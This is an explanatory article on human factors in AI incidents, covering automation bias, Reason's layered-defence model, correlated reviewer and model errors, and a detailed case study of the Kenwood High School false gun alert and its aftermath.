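# Human factors in AI incidents: training gaps, misleading interfaces, authority gradients and time pressure

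## What human factors in an AI incident are

Human factors in an AI incident are the conditions that affect whether the people who use or supervise an AI system catch its errors before they cause harm. The term comes from a field that *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* describes as the study of complex systems and of the relationship between people, their tasks and a changing environment. Psychologists and accident investigators developed the field in cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres, and most of its concepts predate the AI systems they are now applied to. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, refer to hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed AI, algorithms or autonomous systems without adequately training users, clearly communicating the system's limits, or setting policies to guide its use. Four conditions deserve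 separate treatment: inadequate training, interfaces that hide a system's confidence and limits, reluctance to overrule the system or a superior, and pressure for speed.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury to physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes unintentional misuse, so a wrong output that hurts someone only because a tired clerk approved it is still an AI incident.

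Perset and Aranda class a near miss, an event that could have led to harm but did not, as an AI hazard rather than an incident. Definitions vary, however. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near-harms, while legal definitions of a "serious incident" are narrower than the OECD's general one. Near misses are useful for studying human factors because a case in which a reviewer caught the error in time is evidence about what works, and a record of harms alone will not contain it.

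### Contributing factors and blame

A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident more likely or more severe, whether or not it was sufficient to cause it. The idea is standard in aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international rulebook for investigating air accidents, defines a contributing factor as any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The definition, quoted in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, adds that identifying such a factor does not imply fault or liability.

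A condition is a factor in an incident if the incident would have been less likely without it. Blame depends on what a person ought to have done given what they knew and could do. Suppose one nurse covers a night shift that normally has two, because the manager had nobody else to send. The short staffing may well have contributed to a missed alarm, even though nobody behaved badly. A person can also be at fault when no incident occurs, as when a reviewer approves outputs without reading them on a night when every output is correct.

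Investigators keep the two questions apart because the sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, would go further and remove the word "causes" from accident reports. It argues that journalists often read only the chapter with that title and conclude that a few easily avoided mistakes explain everything. Pilots have an obvious interest in such a rule, but their point about hindsight bias, which means judging a past decision by an outcome its maker could not yet know, is still valid.

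"Contributing factor" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the term for an AI system that played a secondary part in an incident, and classifies the human side under overreliance and human error. Accident investigators use the term more broadly, to include people, machines and organisations.

### From output to harm

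In one example from Perset and colleagues, an AI tool suggests a wrong treatment and a physician accepts it. Several steps lie between the suggestion and the patient. The system outputs, say, a drug and a dose. The interface presents this, perhaps as a single line in a box, perhaps with a probability and a note that the developers had little data on children. The physician interprets it as an instruction or as one opinion among several. Her response then depends on conditions at her hospital, such as whether she must justify disagreement in writing, how many patients are waiting, and whether the head of department championed the tool. Finally, a nurse gives the drug.

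This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. The physician overrides the system by rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends. Each of the four factors makes a needed override less likely, but at a different point in the process.

Misleading interfaces act at the second step. Their effect depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated system marks outputs as 90% certain, nine in ten of them are correct. An accurate confidence figure is useless if the screen omits it, and an inaccurate one may be worse than none. Training affects interpretation. A physician who never learned that the tool does poorly on children has no reason to double-check a child's dose. Kahn and colleagues describe the same gap in cars, where drivers may receive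 new driver-assistance functions through a software update with written notes but no exam.

An authority gradient is a difference in perceived status that discourages one party from challenging another. It affects how people respond to an AI system's output. A physician may read the output correctly and doubt it, yet say nothing because she considers the tool more expert than herself, or because the head of department trusts it. More training in how the system works would not necessarily help her. Time pressure also affects the response, since approving is usually quicker than checking. It affects interpretation too, because a person with ten seconds per case reads less of what the interface shows.

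Kahn and colleagues instead group the influences on reliance into user, technical design and organisation. They treat time constraints, workload and stress as a further layer that can worsen or reduce overreliance, but their case studies do not cover it. The chain adds an order to this scheme, which matters for remedies because even a well-trained reviewer cannot act on a warning that the screen leaves out, and a better screen does little for a reviewer who has no time to read it.

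### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contradictory evidence. A cashier shows it when she charges the price on the till while the customer holds up a shelf label with a lower one. Kahn and colleagues cite a far more serious case that didn't involve AI, in which faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those who relied on the software found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the program was faulty.

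Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. In 2016, in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tried the system and wrote that he had driven past his exits while immersed in emails and calls. He knew of no evidence that conflicted with the car's behaviour, but he had stopped looking for any.

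Two further terms describe the resulting errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a driver follows the satnav into a street that has become one-way since its map was updated. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. An investigator can often establish either error from logs and records, but has to infer the bias or complacency behind it, and that inference can be wrong. For example, a driver who had no sign, map or memory to check the satnav against made a commission error without any bias.

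Overreliance means accepting outputs more often than their accuracy in that situation justifies. A tourist whose translation app handles menus well overrelies on it if he trusts it equally with a medicine leaflet, which it translates less accurately. Underuse is the opposite, and means rejecting or ignoring outputs that should be accepted, as when a household takes the battery out of a smoke alarm that reacts to toast. Perset and colleagues give a similar example from driving, in which an automated car changes lanes to avoid a collision and the driver, unaware of the danger, prevents the manoeuvre. Anyone who tests a remedy for overreliance therefore has to count the correct outputs that people now reject as well as the wrong ones they now catch.

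### Reason's layered model

Older theories attributed accidents mostly to the individual. In the domino model of the 1930s, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* traces to Heinrich, five dominoes fall in sequence from social background to injury, and all but the first mainly locate the cause in the person. The review warns that a model's assumptions shape what an analysis finds. An investigator who uses the domino model will tend to find a careless reviewer and not look for other causes.

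The psychologist James Reason proposed the alternative that now dominates safety work. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) argues that an organisation that handles hazards has many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when holes in many layers line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

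Reason gives the holes two origins. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, staffing or policy that exist before an incident and become apparent during it. They come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and those decisions need not have been mistaken. Some latent conditions provoke errors on the spot, such as time pressure, understaffing and inexperience. Others leave lasting holes, such as untrustworthy alarms and indicators. Reason's examples therefore cover three of the four factors (time pressure, training gaps and misleading interfaces) and treat them as conditions that can be found and repaired before an incident. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the theory in four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions,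 supervision and organisational influences. The HFACS classification scheme builds on those levels.

A case without any AI shows the difference this makes. *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) recounts the death of an eight-year-old boy during elective ear surgery. The anaesthetist left the temperature probe and the internal stethoscope unconnected, then stopped charting the boy's pulse and carbon dioxide. Nurses saw him nodding in his chair and did not speak to him because they "were afraid of a confrontation." Helmreich's analysis found nine successive errors, several of them by other people, in what looks like one man's gross negligence. The hospital where they occurred had not acted on reports about the anaesthetist's earlier behaviour, had no policy for monitoring patients, and expected staff to perform when fatigued. The probe's connector did not fit the monitor because the hospital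 had changed brands the day before. The anaesthetist remains at fault, but dismissing him and changing nothing else would have left in place most of the conditions in which the boy died.

### Why safeguards fail together

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. If chance alone lined them up, adding layers would be an easy way to improve safety, because the probability of every layer failing at once would be the product of their individual failure probabilities.

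Take two reviewers who each miss 10% of an AI system's errors, and give them 1,000 wrong outputs. The first misses 100. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she catches 90 of those 100, and 10 errors get past both, or 1%. If she misses exactly the same ones as he does, all 100 get through, which is 10%, and the second review has added cost and no protection. In general:

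P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term decides how much a second check is worth. Engineers in the nuclear industry have a method for estimating it, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), with five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce the five equations to one. If *k* is the miss rate under independence and *a* the degree of dependence between 0 and 1, the conditional miss rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. For the two reviewers, with *k* = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

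| Dependence | Value of *a* | Second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first missed | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park note that THERP's creators assigned values to these levels without a documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their own estimates, from student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, run from about 0.2 to 1 across eight pairs of actions. These are high, but each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. The list includes no pairs without a joint failure, which pushes the figures up. The estimates also concern successive actions by one operator, who probably carries more over from one step to the next than two people would.

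When two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the cause is usually something they share, such as a short training course, a screen, a quota or a manager. A latent condition of this kind weakens several layers of review at once. Even reviewers with nothing in common will miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that each reviewer misses 2% of the easier half of errors and 18% of the harder half, and that their misses are independent within each half. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but the share of errors that both miss is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64%, compared with 1% if every error were equally hard to spot.

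Replacing the second reviewer with another AI model does not remove the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy even when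 their errors are uncorrelated, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's score.

### From cockpits to general-purpose AI

Aviation took up these questions early because air accidents are rare, public and often kill many people at once, which led to exhaustive investigations with published findings. NASA research cited by Helmreich found human error in 70% of air accidents. Training had covered only the technical side of flying until airlines added crew resource management, which teaches crews to brief one another, cross-check and cope with fatigue and stress, and is now compulsory for flight crews worldwide. Several countries set up reporting systems that let pilots describe their own mistakes without punishment. Observers on more than 3,500 ordinary flights recorded an average of two errors per flight, which led researchers to treat error as routine and focus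 on detecting it better. Automation had meanwhile changed the pilot's job, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a task can leave people with the hardest ones.

The systems in that research mostly did one job and failed in ways that a manual could describe. General-purpose AI, which the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, differs in ways that matter for all four factors. Older warning systems produced a light, a tone or a number, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the style gives readers little help in telling them apart.

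An AI system's errors are also harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues call performance "jagged". In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Specific weaknesses like this may not last long as models improve. The unevenness matters because people judge difficulty by human standards, so someone who has just watched a system solve a hard problem will expect it to get an easy one right.

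Preparing people to use an AI system is harder when the system can do many different tasks. A pilot can train for a particular type of aircraft, but the same AI assistant may be used to draft contracts and check drug doses. A course, screen layout or staffing rule that suits contract drafting may be wrong for dose checking, and a user who has seen months of good contracts still knows very little about how often the assistant will get doses right.

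## One incident in detail: the false gun alert at Kenwood High School

The same four factors can cause failures in AI systems that do only one job. On 20 October 2025, software that looks for guns in camera footage raised a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Safety staff spotted the mistake and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police came anyway, 17 minutes after the cancellation, and at gunpoint handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos.

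The designated reviewers did their job, so the question is how the AI's error could still bring armed police after three people had caught it.

### The system and its procedure

The local school district, Baltimore County Public Schools, introduced the software, made by Omnilert, in 2023. The Baltimore Banner reports a three-year contract worth $2.6 million and 9,500 cameras. By late 2025, the software had sent staff thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police.

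Two groups are supposed to check an image before anyone calls the police. Omnilert's monitoring team looks first and forwards the image if it seems to show a gun, as a company spokesperson explained in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it and end the process, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

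### From alert to handcuffs

The district's update gives the times of the main events. Some other details come only from a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home from football practice when Omnilert issued an alert about Allen at 7:04 p.m. According to the students' complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. Where guns are rare, such a rating does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that there is a gun.

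Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a liaison from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Omnilert and the students agree that the original recipients were then sent a cancellation notice.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students allege that she sent him a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. She wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. Because school hours were over, the resource officer called the local precinct.

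The students put the dispatch at 7:21. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to what the district's update calls a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". If the principal did express doubt, it was lost before the report reached the officers.

Officers with drawn guns ordered Allen to the ground and handcuffed him. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they detained all four teenagers and searched one, but the students allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four. About three minutes later, the officers noticed a Doritos bag in a bin and realized what had happened, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*.

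### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints, some that the software was ineffective and others that it targeted students of colour. The office reported in late 2025 that fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

District officials told investigators that principals and other administrators had attended in-person training before the software went live. Investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training. UA.News says that the principal had received no training on Omnilert at all. Missing logs alone would not prove that, since she could have attended an unrecorded session.

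The inspector also examined how the alert appeared on a phone. The cancellation came as a text message, and someone who had opened the image and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook it. This matches the account of the principal, who told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police. The police told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

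WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Cancelling an alert inside the school system therefore does not necessarily stop a response that has started outside it.

The inspector found no racial bias in the software. The reason, according to the Banner, is that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. That does not rule out bias, because a detector that does not use race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for instance if it is less accurate on dark skin in poor light. Only a comparison of false-alert rates between groups would settle the matter.

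The finding also does not settle how people treated the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. The Public Justice Center (2025), an advocacy group, blames biased decisions by administrators and notes that Black students make up 39% of the district's enrolment but receive 62% of its suspensions. Those figures justify asking Davis's question, but they cannot show what influenced the principal that evening.

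### Disputes over the trigger and the design

Omnilert's spokesperson said that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that it still looked like one to most people. Allen saw the image and disagreed. The inspector concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near hip or pocket level, rather than to the bag itself. In Black Enterprise's *Student Handcuffed After Baltimore High School’s AI Security System Mistakes Doritos Bag*, Allen described holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

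These accounts overlap, since Omnilert also mentioned how he held the bag. The inspector's version is harder to reconcile with the district's assurance that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals". How to prevent another false alert depends on the cause. More pictures of packets in the training data might fix a problem with shiny packets, but if a hand at the hip is enough, a student holding a phone could set off the next alert. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that Omnilert has advertised that its system distinguishes guns from mobile phones and hand tools. Rerunning the software on versions of the image with the bag or the hand altered would help to show which explanation is right.

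The second dispute is about whether anything malfunctioned. In the days after the incident, Omnilert said that the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that it had done what it was supposed to do (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*). Both statements are fair if "system" means the software and the official review, because the software flagged a possible gun and people rejected it. But the district's arrangement also sent the image to people with no part in that decision, any of whom could call the police, and this was a latent condition in Reason's sense.

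### How the factors combined

The message format is the best-supported factor. The inspector identified a specific way a user could miss the cancellation, and the principal said she missed it, though she has an interest in the outcome. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that she overrode the cancellation, which implies she knew of it. If she did, the layout of her phone screen explains very little. Phone records might show when she opened the message.

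The inspector found gaps in the training and its records, but it is an inference that better training would have changed the outcome. The inference is reasonable because even the district seemed unsure of the procedure. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. Principals probably had little chance to learn this from experience either, since they see alerts only from their own schools and get far less practice at judging them than central staff, who see alerts from every school.

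The case for training depends partly on when the principal tried to reach safety staff. She said that she had tried, but the published accounts do not give the time. If she tried before 7:17 and got no answer, she had already attempted what the district now tells administrators to do, and the remedy would be a phone number that someone always answers.

Urgency probably mattered, but the inspector's findings do not establish that it did. The principal contacted the resource officer 11 minutes after the cancellation, so she did not face the time pressure of a reviewer with a long queue. She may still have felt that she had to act at once, because if the gun was real, someone could have been killed while she checked. The responding officers had much less time. By the students' timeline, they arrived two minutes after they were dispatched. The students allege that the officers had the picture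 and failed to review it before drawing their guns. The officers could have been rushing, or they could have assumed that someone at the school had already looked at it carefully.

The evidence for an authority gradient is even weaker. Officers acted on a report that began with the most senior person at the school, even though safety staff had rejected the same image. No one has reported that the resource officer or anyone at the precinct doubted her and kept quiet. Police would probably send cars for a report of an armed person at a school no matter who made it. The county police said that their officers responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". Poor communication within the department is at least as plausible an explanation as deference, since ten of its people had received the original alert and one had helped to cancel it.

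### Recommendations and response

The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector also recommended that the district train executive staff and the county police in the notification procedure twice a year.

More reviewers can help catch a wrong output, but each extra person who can act on the raw alert also adds a chance that a cancelled alert will reach the police. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient misses a cancellation and calls the police once in 10,000 alerts. Fifteen recipients would then make a needless call about once in 670 alerts, and three would make one about once in 3,300. At Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day for the county, that would be one needless call about every eight weeks with fifteen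 recipients and about every nine months with three. With a shorter list, however, people in the building may hear of a real gun later.

Moving to the app addresses the fault the inspector could describe most precisely, and it relies less on people's memory than training does. Printing the cancellation across the image would rely on memory even less.

The district said that it would adopt the recommendations and that the inspector's report affirmed its internal review. It also said that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and had reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. None of these steps reduces the number of false alerts. The AI Incident Database lists another false alert attributed to Omnilert that month, at Parkville High, which led staff to relocate students. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System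 After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district was still using the software in all its schools a year later.

### The lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, several police officers and the executive director of school safety, who had helped cancel the alert. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They also allege that the principal and the resource officer joked about the incident by text message afterwards. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols.

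Omnilert has apologised to the students and says it will respond in court. It now stresses that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which the procedure used in October 2025 did not ensure.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the complaint cites the inspector for the claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. According to the Banner's account of the inspector's report, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These claims differ slightly, since an alert that correctly detected an on-duty officer's pistol would not require a call either.

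In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, who said that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". This would describe the responding officers well if they had the picture and never looked at it. It fits the principal less well, because she watched the video, enlarged the image and still thought that the police should come. The alert may have primed her to see a gun, or the picture may have been ambiguous. Omnilert's monitoring team had also judged it a possible gun, but the three people who cancelled the alert decided within two minutes that it was not one.

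## Four explanations of why people fail to stop AI errors

Investigators could explain the Kenwood incident in at least four ways. The principal may not have known the procedure. Her phone may have made the cancellation too easy to miss. The district had chosen to send raw alerts to many people who could each call the police. Perhaps no school administrator should have had to judge a gun alert. Each explanation belongs to an older school of thought about why people fail to stop a machine's errors. These schools of thought overlap, and some of the writers below belong to more than one, but their members disagree about what to change first.

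### Users need competence and accountability

Courts and professional regulators usually focus first on the person who signs the work. For lawyers in England and Wales, the main statement of this approach is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases of actual or suspected use of generative AI to write court documents that nobody checked. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The judges saw this as little different from lawyers' existing responsibility for their trainees' work.

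Medical regulators take a similar view. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians ultimately responsible for harm from the AI tools they use. Physicians should be able to give a reason both for following a recommendation and for departing from it, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) tells doctors to learn a tool's main capabilities and limitations and to check its output as far as is reasonably practicable.

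This view is most persuasive where checking is quick and gives a clear answer. A lawyer, for example, can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. In a New York trademark dispute described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did the reply brief he proposed next. He had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Checking them would have prevented the errors without any redesign of the chatbot. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

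Kahn and colleagues make a milder version of the argument, in which the main problem is ignorance. They argue that misunderstanding a system's capabilities or limits contributes significantly to harm, and they want users to have to meet standards before operating it. Their example is Tesla, which marketed a driver-assistance package as "Full Self-Driving". US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, but again required no training.

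People who hold this view would therefore begin by requiring users to qualify before they use AI and penalizing those who fail to check its output. But some of the worst offenders already knew about the risk. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. The partner had eleven years' experience and had published on the dangers of unverified AI. Another court had already sanctioned her for a motion with at least 12 invalid citations. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, but had not understood that it could invent case law.

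A Louisiana lawyer received an even more specific warning when a law clerk found fabricated quotes in his first draft, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He asked the chatbot that had written the draft to correct the errors, then filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, which seems unlikely to teach him more about fabricated quotes than the clerk already had.

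A defender of accountability could answer that these penalties were too small or came too late. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court documents with AI hallucinations, which had reached 1,870 cases by 11 August 2026, according to Sugar (2026) in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*. The total keeps rising as courts get stricter, but it cannot settle the question because lawyers are also using AI more and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. A fair test would compare the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations before and after a court raised its penalties.

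Accountability rules can also discourage overrides if they require more work from people who disagree with the system. In New Zealand, a doctor should record the use of AI whenever it influences a clinical decision. If she rejects a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, she should also record why. She doesn't have to explain accepting the same recommendation in the course of usual practice, so a busy doctor has a small incentive to agree. The FSMB asks for a reason either way, which removes the imbalance but adds paperwork.

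### Design produces the error

A rival view holds that good people fail because designers give them a job nobody could do well. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic statement of this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and aircraft rather than AI.

She argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The operator also has to watch the automatic system, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it fails.

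Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of watching the automation, a former expert may perform like a novice. But operators have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

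An operator's knowledge also fades. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

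Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do that and must decide with minimal information.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but she may write down the numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

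Bainbridge concludes that automation can take away the easy parts of a job and make the hard parts harder. She writes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. She suggests a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously and, if operators have to check their decisions, to make them by methods and at a speed that operators can follow.

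The argument fits some AI incidents much better than others. It applies to a driver who has to retake the wheel after an hour of watching a car steer itself, but not very well to the lawyers, because they still knew how to look up a case and faced no emergency. Bainbridge's point about knowledge may apply to future lawyers, though, since those who have never researched a question without AI may be less able to recognize an improbable citation.

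The psychologist Donald Norman gave a narrower explanation in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990). He blamed poor feedback from automation that was powerful enough to take over a task but not to handle everything that could go wrong. One of his cases was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance, which hid it from the crew. By the time they understood the problem, the aircraft was out of control, and it fell about 30,000 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggested that a human co-pilot flying in the autopilot's place would probably have told the captain that the plane needed more and more correction.

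Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, described a related failure called automation surprise, in which a system does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. In *Automation Surprises* (1997), written with Charles Billings, they traced it to systems that have many modes, can change mode without a direct command and give weak feedback about what they are doing. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain and 87 people died.

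Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, shows how feedback can discourage the right action. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots made a basic flying error, pulling the nose up until the wings stalled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the angle of the wings then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the stall warning returned.

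Designers would therefore change the system before trying to change the user. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in crash investigations that drivers using partial automation can disengage from driving for long periods, and that monitoring their contact with the steering wheel, the usual way of keeping them engaged, is inadequate. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* adds that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring systems. Requiring drivers to pass a licence test would not enable a steering-wheel sensor to detect whether they are looking at the road.

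The design explanation is weaker when it implies that there is one correct design. Kahn and colleagues describe how Airbus and Boeing have followed opposite philosophies. Airbus sets hard limits that the pilot normally cannot exceed, while Boeing warns the pilot but lets her exceed them. Both companies' aircraft are very safe overall, though both have had disasters. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people after the company added flight-control software without explaining it adequately to pilots. The pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if a manufacturer applies it consistently and tells users about any exceptions. Communication and training are therefore part of good design.

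### Organisations produce the error

An explanation that covers only the interface leaves out the people who bought the system, decided staffing and set the targets. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's criticism to their own discipline, arguing that its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce. For instance, an added warning gives a reviewer who already has too little time more to read.

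The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen set out the best-known model of the organisational view in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if work crosses the first, staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff push it away from exhaustion by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

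This movement, which later writers call drift, is hard to notice. Staff and managers see costs and workload every day, but they may not learn where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it. Layers of defence make drift even harder to notice. If a reviewer skips a check and a colleague catches the error, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. The colleague may be taking shortcuts of her own for the same reason. Rasmussen argued that the conditions for such an accident are already in place, and that if one person's slip had not triggered it, another's probably would have. He wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and teach people to recover near it, because the pressures outlast campaigns for stricter compliance.

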